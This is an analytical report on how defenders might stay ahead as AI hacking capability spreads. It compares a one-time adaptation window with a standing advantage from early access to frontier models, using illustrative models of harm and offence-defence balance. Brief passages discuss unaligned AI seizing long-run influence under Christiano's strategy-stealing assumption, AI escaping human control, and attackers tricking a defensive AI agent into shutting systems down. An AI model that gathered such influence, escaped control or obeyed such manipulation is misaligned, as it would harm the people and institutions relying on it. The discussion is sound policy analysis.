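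A is probably the least certain quantity. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with AI-related shocks by first defining the outcome of interest and the capacities thought to produce it, then choosing ways to measure them. This could reveal which sectors are slow to adapt, but a measure of general resilience would not be enough to predict when the water company will be ready.

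### Two ways to lengthen the window

Toner proposes making W earlier through better forecasting and S later through limited delays to the spread of new models. The table applies both changes to the invented example.

| | Window | Browser maker (needs 3 months) | Water company (needs 18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 months | 3 months early | 12 months late |
| Warning 5 months earlier | 11 months | 8 months early | 7 months late |
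| Spread 7 months later | 13 months | 10 months early | 5 months late |
| Both | 18 months | 15 months early | Just in time |

Uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, are one way to improve forecasting. Based on such tests, Toner judged in 2025 that the window had already opened for models that could help novices create known pathogens.

People sometimes act on much earlier warnings. Carlini and colleagues note that in 2016 the US standards agency NIST began work on encryption that could resist quantum computers, which were then probably more than a decade away. But defenders know less about a threat when the warning comes earlier. The water company is unlikely to replace its computers because of a trend line, so it may not use all of an extra five months of warning.

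Companies can delay the spread by keeping new models private for a time, or by using what Bernardi and colleagues call staged release, in which a developer gradually makes a model available to more people. Either approach also delays the benefits and can slow defenders down. Saxe argues that defenders should have wide access to the best closed models because the speed of adoption matters more than restriction. In the example, suppose the seven-month delay also keeps the new model from the water company's suppliers, so the work takes four months longer. The company then gains only three months.

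### From one window to a series

The argument so far covers one capability, and defenders may finish adapting to it within a single window. Each time frontier models gain another capability that requires new protection, defenders get a new warning and a new deadline. This cycle ends only if frontier models stop gaining such capabilities.

If preparing for each new capability takes at least as long as the time between warnings, defenders are always preparing. They can then miss deadlines even if they could meet each one on its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning comes every four months, each capability spreads six months after its warning, and one team needs five months to prepare for each. If the team prepares for one capability at a time, it will be ready for the third a month after that capability spreads.

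| Warning | Team starts | Team finishes | Capability spreads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 6 | 1 month early |
| Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 10 | Month 10 | Just in time |
| Month 8 | Month 10 | Month 15 | Month 14 | 1 month late |
| Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 20 | Month 18 | 2 months late |

Every round meets the timing condition, since five months is less than six, yet the team falls further behind each time. A second team would solve the problem, but the government would have to employ both permanently.

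Published estimates are worryingly close to these figures. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, cites estimates that AI cyber capabilities double every four months and that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If each doubling opened a new window, one or two would always be open. In the Lyptus study that The Decoder describes, the doubling time and the lag of open models are both 5.7 months, so each window would open just as the last one closed.

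But a doubling doesn't always require new protection. An attacker who can automate ten hours of expert work instead of five is no closer to reaching a computer with no network connection. How much the windows overlap therefore depends more on how many new capabilities each round of hardening protects against than on the speed of AI progress. Replacing unsafe programming languages might protect against many, while repairing individual flaws might protect against only one.

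If each round of adaptation covers little, the one-time window starts to resemble a standing advantage. Under either reading, defenders then need permanent teams with early access to the newest models. In *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026), security professionals say of the race to find and patch holes, "We're going to be doing this forever". Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a continual cycle, in which society identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures the results.

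AI companies often describe the lag in terms of both a one-time window and a standing advantage. Anthropic described Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, as a step towards "a durable advantage", although the programme's immediate purpose was to secure important systems before similar models spread. The two readings still differ on what happens if defenders lose access to new models, but they differ less if each round of repairs needs the newest model.

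### The view that defence wins in the long run

Carlini and colleagues expect a dangerous transition, after which AI will help defenders more than attackers. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people correctly feared that they would help attackers find flaws faster. Today fuzzers are a standard defensive tool, and the OSS-Fuzz project runs them on important open-source software.

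The argument is that developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release new code, so attackers never can exploit them. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing hardware and control the software under attack. If this is right, defenders don't need a better model than attackers in the long run, and the window matters because it helps them get through the transition with less damage.

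The comparison with fuzzers is encouraging but imperfect. A fuzzer produces a crash, and a skilled person must then work out how to turn it into an attack. Mythos Preview can often do both, so attackers gain more from it than they did from fuzzers. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, an intensively fuzzed video library. Fuzzing had evidently made such software safer but left some flaws in place, and a later model may likewise find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

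Carlini and colleagues give no date for the end of the transition, and they expect models to keep getting better at attack. If each major improvement starts a new transition, the long run could be far off. Toner told Cognitive Revolution that it is "quite naive" to relax because AI will eventually favour defenders. AI might one day help developers prove mathematically that their code behaves as intended, but infrastructure operators would still take far longer to install that code than an attacker would take to use a new model. She still thinks people respond better to the idea of a transition period than to the idea of permanent danger.

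### Very fast progress

Toner does not claim her strategy will definitely work. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so quickly that several new kinds of misuse appear within a few years, alongside economic disruption, international turmoil and the possible loss of control over AI systems. The timing condition would then be harder to meet, because warnings would arrive faster while the water company would still need 18 months, and the same officials and engineers would have to deal with several threats at once. Bernardi and colleagues add that some damage may be irreversible, in which case adapting well later would not undo it.

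Even then, Toner thinks using each window well is a better aim than restricting access. Her argument covers only people who misuse AI, though. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have adapted to dangerous tools many times but have never faced machines more capable than themselves.

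## The argument for a standing advantage

The main rival to Toner's argument is that defenders can use frontier models against anything less advanced. Toner has heard people make this case and illustrates it with both the hacking example and a medical one, in which scientists could use Claude 5's biomedical knowledge to develop vaccines against viruses that someone engineered with Claude 4.

If this were generally true, it would weaken Toner's case against restricting access, because a government would only need to keep attackers away from the frontier, which few companies can reach. She accepts defence with better models as one way to use an adaptation window well, alongside many measures that don't involve AI, but not as a reason to aim for indefinite restriction.

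Pilz and colleagues argue that because large compute investors may keep their lead as older capabilities spread, they could offer tools that automatically detect and respond to attacks by weaker models. These investors could also find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, or detect disinformation. Pilz and colleagues expect these defences to fail in some fields that strongly favour attackers.

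Ee and Kraprayoon, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), turned the idea into a policy aim in a 2025 report, where they coined the term "differential access". They define the "differential" as the gap between attackers and defenders, and ask how society can maximise it. Giving defenders better models is only one way to do so. Developers could also train models on data for work that mostly helps defenders, such as writing patches, sorting security alerts and responding to incidents. Defenders might then have more usable capability than attackers, even if both sides' models do equally well on general tests.

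For the advantage to be a standing one, five things have to remain true as each new model appears:

1. Frontier models stay ahead of the models attackers use.
2. Defenders get each new model first.
3. They put it to work before attackers have its equal.
4. A better model gives better protection.
5. No serious attacker has a frontier model of its own.

### Whose lead it is

The evidence supports the first premise fairly well. Since 2023, estimates have consistently put open-weight models some months behind the frontier, and there is little sign yet that AI hacking ability is close to its limit.

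However, several companies share the lead, and none of them controls it alone. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar scores on cybersecurity tests. If OpenAI had published GPT-5.5's weights, Anthropic's chosen defenders would have lost most of their head start almost at once. A standing advantage therefore requires every company at the frontier, including any that reaches it later, to give defenders access first.

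### Getting each new model first

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Anthropic added roughly 150 in June. Its June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme had therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

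Most of the others don't need the model itself if someone upstream uses it for them. Many of the organisations Anthropic added in June maintain software that others rely on, and Anthropic estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In August it began putting Mythos 5 into other companies' security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users of these products receive a patch or an alert but can't ask the model to write an attack. This is a sensible way to reach more defenders without giving criminals the same capability.

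In October, Anthropic made the promise most important to a standing advantage. Security professionals who pass its checks can now apply for access to its most capable models and, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*, "new models moving forward". Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate similar agreements for federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators, covering current and future models.

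Under such promises, the developer still decides who counts as a defender. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Everyone else could use Fable 5, a public model with stronger safeguards, but Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the safeguards were deliberately conservative and might block some legitimate security work.

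Defenders can also lose access they already have. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes one interruption in June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the White House. It quotes Gloster, who warned that a blunt restriction "can hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams", because security companies employ people from many countries. Defenders whose protection depends on always having the newest model are especially vulnerable to such interruptions.

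### Putting it to work in time

One reader commented under Toner's essay that "automation isn't automatic". A hospital needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into operations that can't stop, and Ee and Kraprayoon warn that this capacity takes time to build. Rushing can also cause harm, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

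Suppose that attackers get an equally good model L months after defenders do, that attackers need a months to put it to work, and that defenders need d months. Defenders then have the capability in use

L + a − d

months before attackers.

Suppose, for illustration, that widely available models lag the frontier by six months (L = 6) and attackers need one month to adopt a new model (a = 1). A cloud company that also needs one month is six months ahead of attackers. A hospital that needs nine months is two months behind them, even though it was entitled to the model first. If new models keep arriving, the hospital is always using one that is nine months behind the frontier while attackers use one that is seven months behind, so priority access gives the hospital no standing advantage.

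Defenders can reduce d by building products in which one model can replace another. Anthropic did this with Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Its scans began running on Mythos 5 on 21 August 2026, about eleven weeks before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model that AISI found comparable. Mythos 5 dates from June, so these customers had it for only about half the lag.

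Even then, a person must review and approve every patch that Claude Security suggests. CSIS warns that if defenders keep working mainly at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws faster than legitimate users can develop and deploy patches. So the third premise is plausible for work done inside a product, such as scanning code or sorting alerts, but much weaker where people must still test and install something.

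### How much protection a better model buys

Models search for flaws partly by chance, so a better model may miss some that a weaker one finds. Defenders with the better model may therefore leave some flaws within the attackers' reach.

A program might have 1,000 flaws, of which the attackers' model finds 300 and the defenders' model finds 600. Assume defenders repair every flaw they find. If their model finds everything the attackers' model does, attackers have nothing left to exploit. If the two sets overlap only by chance, defenders miss 40% of the attackers' 300 flaws, which leaves 120. Some flaws are harder for every model to find, so the real number is probably between 0 and 120, though an attacker may need only one.

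Better models can also cost more to run. According to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much as smaller models. They compare relying too heavily on such models to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions of dollars. A utility with a fixed budget might be safer checking all its systems with a modest model than checking a few with the best one.

Repair remains another limit, and Anthropic too now calls it the bottleneck. Mythos Preview can help, and many partners use it to write patches and check new code before release. But if the next model finds twice as many flaws and does little to help with testing and installing patches, users will not be twice as safe.

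In other fields, a better model might not help at all. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker predictor. Defenders would then have a standing advantage in capability, but it would not protect anyone from that agent.

### Attackers with frontier models of their own

The argument applies best to criminals who rely on downloaded models and worst to states with their own AI developers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, and a government that works closely with a developer may not have to wait for public release. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't publish its weights until November, so anyone with inside access could have used it before ordinary criminals.

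States can also steal a model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that restricting a powerful model to selected defenders makes it a valuable target, and that its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner with access. The second and fifth premises therefore conflict, because giving the model to more defenders spreads the protection but also gives thieves more places to steal it from.

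Defenders have a standing advantage against a rival state only if their own country's developers stay well ahead and keep their models secure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". This is much harder than staying ahead of the models anyone can download, because China trains strong models of its own and may already have one like Mythos Preview. A few months' lead over such an opponent may still be useful, but it is a less dependable advantage than the simple version of the argument assumes.

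Defenders in many other countries can't rely on the fifth premise. Agencies such as GCHQ both defend and attack, so if they receive frontier models early, the foreign organisations they target face a better-equipped opponent.

### More copies when the models are equal

Pilz and colleagues argue that large compute investors could keep an advantage even if performance approaches a ceiling and models converge in quality. These investors would no longer have a much better model, but they could still run more copies of it than attackers can, or run them faster.

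Some evidence suggests that more computing power can make up for a weaker model. In the Lyptus study that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.3 Codex completed hacking tasks 3.4 times as long when given five times as many tokens. At the study's rate, with task length doubling every 5.7 months, the same gain from better models would have taken about ten months, which is longer than the lag.

Attackers can use the same method. If open-weight models benefit as much from extra tokens, an attacker who spends five times as much on each task could make up for a six-month lag. But that assumption is doubtful. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, although each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Extra attempts help most when a model sometimes succeeds, and don't help when it lacks a skill the task requires.

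Prices also affect how many attempts each side can afford. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Defenders can download the cheaper model too, so neither side has to pay more when the models are equally capable. However, a defender committed to an expensive closed model might spend about 45 times as much as an attacker to make the same number of attempts.

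A larger budget lets defenders run a model more times. Suppose both sides use a model that has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw on each run, and apply it to the program with 1,000 flaws. If defenders run it ten times and repair everything it finds, about 28 flaws remain (1,000 × 0.7¹⁰). An attacker who then runs the same model once will find about 8 of these, and one who runs it three times will find about 19. The extra computing power removes over 97% of the flaws but does not keep the attacker out. This example probably overstates how many flaws the attacker would find, because those that survive ten runs are likely to be harder than average to detect.

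Defenders may have far more computing power in total than attackers, but each defender may have less than an attacker can use against it. Suppose a thousand hospitals together can spend a hundred times as much on computing as an attacker. If each protects only itself, it has on average a tenth of what the attacker can spend on a single target. The hospitals regain the full hundredfold advantage if they all use the same software and pool their money to check it. Defenders' greater total computing power is therefore more useful for protecting shared software than for protecting each hospital's own network.

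### The strategy-stealing assumption

The idea that the better-resourced side can hold its position has a more general form, based on the "strategy-stealing" proof for certain games in which an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then copy, or "steal", that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

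In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applies this to unaligned AI systems, meaning those whose goals conflict with what people want. The assumption is that, whatever strategy such an AI uses to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence". Flexible influence is power, such as money or control of a company, that people can later use for whatever they decide they want.

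Suppose a hundred groups have equal resources, and one of them is an unaligned AI. If each of the other groups can copy whatever the AI does, the AI should end up with about 1% of the influence. The same reasoning suggests that defenders should keep most of the computing power if they start with most of it and can match any method attackers use. This does not require defenders to have better models, so it supports the computing-power fallback more directly than it supports a lead in quality.

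Christiano allows for exceptions. People who care less than others about the long run will have less influence over it, which may give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage. In the discussion under the post, Christiano adds that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". The researcher Wei Dai suggests there that people may be unable to copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand.

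Each of these has a counterpart in cybersecurity. Organisations that chronically underspend on security have resources but don't use them to compete. Others may trust a defensive AI tool that turns out to be unreliable. A small water company may be unable to understand a new method of attack, let alone match it, however much computing power defenders have in total.

Wei Dai also distinguishes between capturing a similar amount of influence and getting a good outcome. This seems to me the biggest obstacle to using the strategy-stealing assumption here. An attacker who shuts down a hospital may gain no lasting influence, and the hospital gains nothing by copying the attack. The assumption gives some reason to expect defenders to stay powerful overall, but very little to expect them to prevent every catastrophe.

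Wei Dai suggested treating the strategy-stealing assumption as a goal, and Christiano agreed that research aimed at making it true deserved a better name. A standing advantage is also easier to justify as a goal than as an assumption, because defenders with more resources don't automatically hold their position, but policy can make them more likely to.

### What "permanent advantage" means

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. In June it wrote that it hoped to enable "a permanent advantage for defenders". In the same announcement, it forecast that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and said they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

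These statements can both be true, but only if the advantage doesn't depend on keeping Mythos Preview exclusive. It could come from repairs that still work after attackers have an equal model, or from giving defenders a better model each time attackers catch up. Only the second is a standing advantage, since the benefit of the repairs would remain even if defenders never received another model.

Anthropic's plans include both a one-time window to adapt and a standing advantage for defenders. Its June announcement mentions using models to rebuild old software in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of flaw. In August it created a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, to help secure open-source software, partly for projects that want to become "resistant to whole classes of attack". These attempts at lasting repairs fit well with Anthropic's August description of Glasswing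 as "a window of time". But Anthropic had also given Glasswing members Mythos 5 as the successor to Mythos Preview, and in October it promised verified defenders future models too.

The ambiguity matters because Anthropic could eventually close its access programme without undoing the protection if the advantage comes from lasting repairs, but could never safely close it if the advantage depends on renewed models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in renewal. Once partners had used their free credits, it planned to charge them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. This doesn't make the argument for renewal wrong, but customers should ask which of their defences would still work without paid access.

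At least one rival moved slightly faster than forecast. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five months after the June announcement. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had opened applications for access to Mythos 5.1 and to Opus 5.5, which it called its most capable cyber model yet. Defenders who obtained access in time renewed their lead before the older capability spread, as the argument for a standing advantage requires. How much safer this made them depends on what they did with the newer models.

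## What each reading assumes about attack and defence

The two readings differ most over what happens when attackers and defenders use equally good models. People who see the lag as a window expect that society can prepare well enough to live with this parity. People who rely on a standing advantage can accept that parity would be dangerous, because they plan to keep defenders' models better than attackers'.

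### A simple model of harm

This report compares the two readings using a new model, which doesn't come from proponents of either. Let a be the attackers' capability, d the defenders' capability, and h the hardening that defenders have built up. Yearly harm, H(a, d, h), rises with a and falls as d or h rises. Let H* be the most yearly harm that society will accept.

The window reading needs the following to hold for every level of capability that attackers reach:

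H(a, a, h) ≤ H*, for some h that society can afford.

Attackers and defenders are equally capable, so *a* stands for the capability of both. The hardening required may grow as attackers improve, but defenders must still be able to carry it out.

The standing reading needs a lead, L, that defenders can sustain, such that

H(a, a + L, h) ≤ H*.

The standing-advantage reading can work with weaker defences, since it allows harm to be far above H* at parity, but it depends more on institutions, which must never let the lead lapse for long.

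Suppose society will accept $10 million a year of harm from one kind of attack. With existing hardening, attackers would do $40 million of harm a year if their AI matched the defenders', but only $8 million if defenders kept a certain lead. More hardening would reduce the harm at parity to $9 million. If that hardening costs $20 million, society can pay for it during the lag and then do without the lead, as the window reading assumes. If it costs $50 billion, nobody will pay, and defenders have to keep their lead.

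A constant lead is enough only if harm depends solely on the gap between attackers and defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models harm from sophisticated attackers this way, so equal gains on both sides cancel out. It also allows harm to accelerate as attackers pull ahead, in which case stopping them from overtaking defenders is worth more than extending a lead that is already large. But if better AI also lets attackers do more damage with each successful attack, harm can rise while the gap stays the same. Defenders then need a growing lead or more hardening.

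Prevention and response also reduce harm in different ways. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a game in which a defender invests first and an attacker then decides how much effort to make. Prevention makes a break-in less likely, but only faster response shortens it. The best plan put all the additional money into response when attacking was very cheap, but funded both when attacking cost twice as much. These results come from one choice of parameters, but they suggest that very cheap attacks could make prevention alone a poor investment.

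### Four cases

| Case | Harm at parity | Harm with a sustained lead | Reading that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence holds at parity | Acceptable, with affordable hardening | Acceptable | Window |
| Defence holds only with a lead | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Standing advantage |
| Attack wins despite a lead | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Neither |
| The capability has a ceiling | Levels off | The lead disappears | Window, if affordable hardening makes the final level acceptable |

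Defenders can hold off attackers with equally capable AI when some protection keeps working however good that AI becomes. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) points out that engineers can mathematically prove some software secure, and that even a superhuman AI could not then break it directly. The AI could still attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as reliable hardware, but defenders would have much less to guard. A lead would still be useful, but society would not need it to stay safe.

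If defence works only while defenders have better models than attackers, preparation will stop protecting them once attackers catch up. This could be true of detecting intruders on a company network, if an intruder with an equally good model can usually pass for an employee. The window reading would then be falsely reassuring, because no feasible amount of work before attackers catch up would be enough.

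If attackers still prevail when defenders have better AI, neither reading offers a way to keep harm at an acceptable level. Biology may be an example, since Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Governments would then have to reduce the number of people who attempt attacks, keep the capability from spreading, or accept more harm than they want. Toner's objections to long-term control still apply, but a government has more reason to attempt it if nothing else works.

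The window is one-time if the attack has a ceiling, beyond which better AI makes little difference. Once a cloned voice is good enough to fool anyone on the telephone, for example, a better cloning model helps a fraudster very little. Pilz and colleagues expect developers behind the frontier to reach the same ceiling eventually, so defenders can't keep a lead in quality. If banks can reduce the fraud to a tolerable level by calling customers back on a known number, they don't have to prepare for a still better voice. If no affordable measure works, the harm stays too high.

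A domain can move from one case to another as both sides improve, even if neither side gains on the other.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show why the offence-defence balance may change when both sides spend more. Analysts have often expressed the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3:1, which implies that $6 million would beat a $2 million defence. But a wall along half of a border does little good, because an army can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. Doubling both sides' budgets could therefore help the defender.

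Garfinkel and Dafoe write the attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. The balance between attack and defence can then be measured by the ratio of investments an attacker needs for a given level of success, or by the success an attacker gets from a given ratio. They ask how each measure changes as D grows.

One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds flaws at random, and defenders repair all those they find. If attackers find A flaws and defenders find D, the expected number of zero days is

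A × (100 − D) / 100.

The middle column of the table applies this formula at parity. The last column adds a two-to-one lead, which is not in their example.

| Flaws attackers find | Zero days if defenders find as many | Zero days if defenders find twice as many, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 30 | 21 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 70 | 21 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At parity, the number of zero days rises to 25 and then falls to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, extra effort on both sides helps attackers, because they find flaws that defenders missed. Later it helps defenders, because few flaws remain that they haven't found.

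The value of a lead depends on how many flaws attackers find. When they find 10, a two-to-one lead removes one zero day compared with parity. When they find 50, it removes all 25. If society can tolerate ten zero days, parity leaves too many whenever each side finds between 12 and 88 flaws. The two-to-one lead leaves too many only when attackers find between 14 and 36.

In this model, a lead helps defenders through a dangerous period, after which defence holds even against attackers with equally capable AI. The result gives some theoretical support to Carlini and colleagues, who expect a difficult transition before AI favours defenders. Both readings could be right about the same software at different times.

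Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern:

1. Defenders win at any point they cover fully. In the example, a flaw that both sides find gets repaired.
2. With enough investment, defenders can cover every point.
3. With less investment, they leave gaps that attackers can exploit.
4. Attackers achieve almost nothing overall if they fail at every point, but something substantial if they succeed at even one.

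Ground invasions can meet these conditions too, because a front line has a limited length and an army can eventually cover all of it. Missile defence probably can't, because a warship can't fill the sky with interceptors and so never reaches full coverage. Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping it. A quarter of the missiles get through, so on average 4 missiles produce one hit and 40 produce ten. If each interceptor worked 90% of the time, 40 missiles would produce an average of 0.4 hits, but hits would still rise in proportion to the number of missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe think full coverage is more plausible against swarms of drones, because defensive drones can hover and fight several opponents in turn.

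They treat better tools for finding flaws as extra investment by both sides, so AI progress moves everyone down the table. AI may also help defenders if automated tools tend to find the same flaws, because attackers would then have fewer that defenders haven't found. However, the simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but real software changes constantly.

It also assumes that defenders search as hard as attackers and repair what they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many organisations don't. According to the UK government figures it cites, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

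This neglect may have seemed reasonable when there were too few skilled attackers to target everyone, but AI reduces the effort each attack takes. If an organisation never repairs anything, D stays at zero and attackers can use every flaw they find. Any advance at the frontier then helps only the attackers.

### Why AI has no single effect on the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe technologies that increase what attackers and defenders can invest, create new forms of conflict, or change how an existing form works. AI could do all three in cybersecurity at once, which makes its overall effect hard to predict.

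Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. For each, Lohn asked what better AI would change. Lohn listed 44 possible effects but reached no single answer about whether attackers or defenders gain.

Some of AI's effects work against each other within the same organisation. AI can help a hospital test an update before installing it, but developers may use AI to write far more software that needs updating. An AI agent can guard the hospital's network all night, but an attacker might trick it into shutting down the systems it is supposed to protect.

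Defenders would keep one advantage even if the lag disappeared and everyone could download the best model. Inside its own network, a company can run as large a model as it can afford. An intruder must either use a small model or exchange data with an outside server, which may reveal the break-in. This advantage doesn't help against attackers who study open-source software on their own computers, though.

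As in the earlier example of a program with 1,000 flaws, a lead is worth much more if the better AI finds every flaw the weaker one finds than if each side finds a random subset of them. Lohn does not settle which case is closer to the truth.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) are more willing to make an overall forecast in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. They expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, and think the balance could later favour defenders. This resembles offensive-then-defensive scaling, but they think the second stage depends on a coordinated effort, not just on more capable AI on both sides. That effort includes designing software to be secure and giving defenders early access to new models.

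### The argument that the balance rarely changes

Some sceptics think the debate exaggerates how much technology shifts the balance between attack and defence. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cybercriminals have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of the population, show no clear long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft.

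A possible explanation is that most attackers must also defend themselves. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that helps attackers may therefore not change the overall distribution of power much. If AI follows this pattern, defenders whose AI is as capable as the attackers' can probably protect themselves with roughly the effort that people already make.

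However, the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break their walls, and machine guns and barbed wire made attacks much harder in the First World War. Deaths in war are a poor measure of these shifts, because leaders fight different wars when attack becomes easier or harder. A stable outcome can also be expensive to maintain. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a projection that organisations would spend $213 billion on cyberdefence in 2025. Cybercrime might have been far worse without this spending.

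The explanation also fits armies better than lone attackers. Someone who wants to release a pathogen does not need to hold territory afterwards and may not expect to survive. Modern weapons have greatly increased the number of people one person can kill, even if they have not changed the balance between states. The sceptics are probably right that a new technology rarely changes everything, but that is not very reassuring where one attacker can do enormous damage.

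### A thousand attempts

A lead that makes each attack much less likely to succeed may still not prevent a catastrophe, because attackers can try again. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for this. If a target has n layers of defence, and each layer fails with probability p, one attack gets through with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through is

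1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of success when attackers and defenders have equally capable AI, and a 1% chance when defenders have a lead. The last column of the table shows a much stronger defence.

| Independent attempts | 10% chance each | 1% chance each | 1 in 100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1% |

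With a thousand attempts, at least one is almost certain to succeed whether or not defenders have the lead. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, defenders must cut the chance for each attempt to about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than the 1% they achieved with the lead.

For a bank fighting fraud, the lead is still very useful. If each successful fraud costs $5,000, a thousand attempts cost the bank about $500,000 at parity and $50,000 with the lead. The total damage is the sum of the individual losses, so stopping nine-tenths of the frauds that would have succeeded prevents nine-tenths of the damage, and the bank can accept the rest as a business expense.

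If a single success could kill thousands of people, the same lead reduces the chance of disaster from 65% to 10% when there are only ten attempts, but barely changes it when there are a thousand. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the quality of the defence, and a model that gives many more people the means to attack can cancel out a lead. Time matters too, because even a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, so an advantage that is meant to be permanent has to be very reliable.

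Extra layers of defence can reduce risk far more than a modest lead can. If each layer fails 10% of the time, two layers let through 1 in 100 attacks and five let through 1 in 100,000. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential increases in the number of attacks. This supports the window reading in cases where people can add such layers and leave them in place.

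The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If one stolen administrator's password opens all five, they amount to a single layer. It also assumes that the attacks are independent. A worm that tries the same trick on the same defence a thousand times has in effect made only one attempt. Lohn worries that AI agents could make each attempt different and learn from their failures.

In Lohn's version with learning, a defence that an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker. The attacker then needs an average of n(1 − p)/p attempts to get through all n layers, where p is the chance that a layer fails. With five layers that each fail 10% of the time, that is 45 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for an attacker who never learns. Defenders therefore have far fewer attempts in which to catch an attacker who learns.

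Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 defences, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that anyone gets through unnoticed is just under 5%. If they notice 10% of attempts, it falls to about 1 in 100 million.

That is a strong argument for a standing advantage, as long as a better model can produce the improvement in detection. But the result depends on defenders repairing every broken layer each time they catch an attacker. If attackers' models later become better at hiding and the detection rate falls back to 5%, the risk returns to nearly 5%.

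### Practical tests for placing a domain

Researchers could find out which case applies by leaving a defence unchanged, attacking it with each new frontier model, and measuring how fast its protection decays. If it blocks 90% of attacks this year and 88% next year, it provides close to lasting hardening, but if it blocks 90% in January and only 45% in July, it needs constant replacement.

Even if defences decay quickly, defenders need a lead only if replacing those defences takes a better model than the attackers have. Researchers should test this as well as the rate of decay. If a model no better than the attackers' is enough, defence holds at parity, though society must pay for the replacement work indefinitely.

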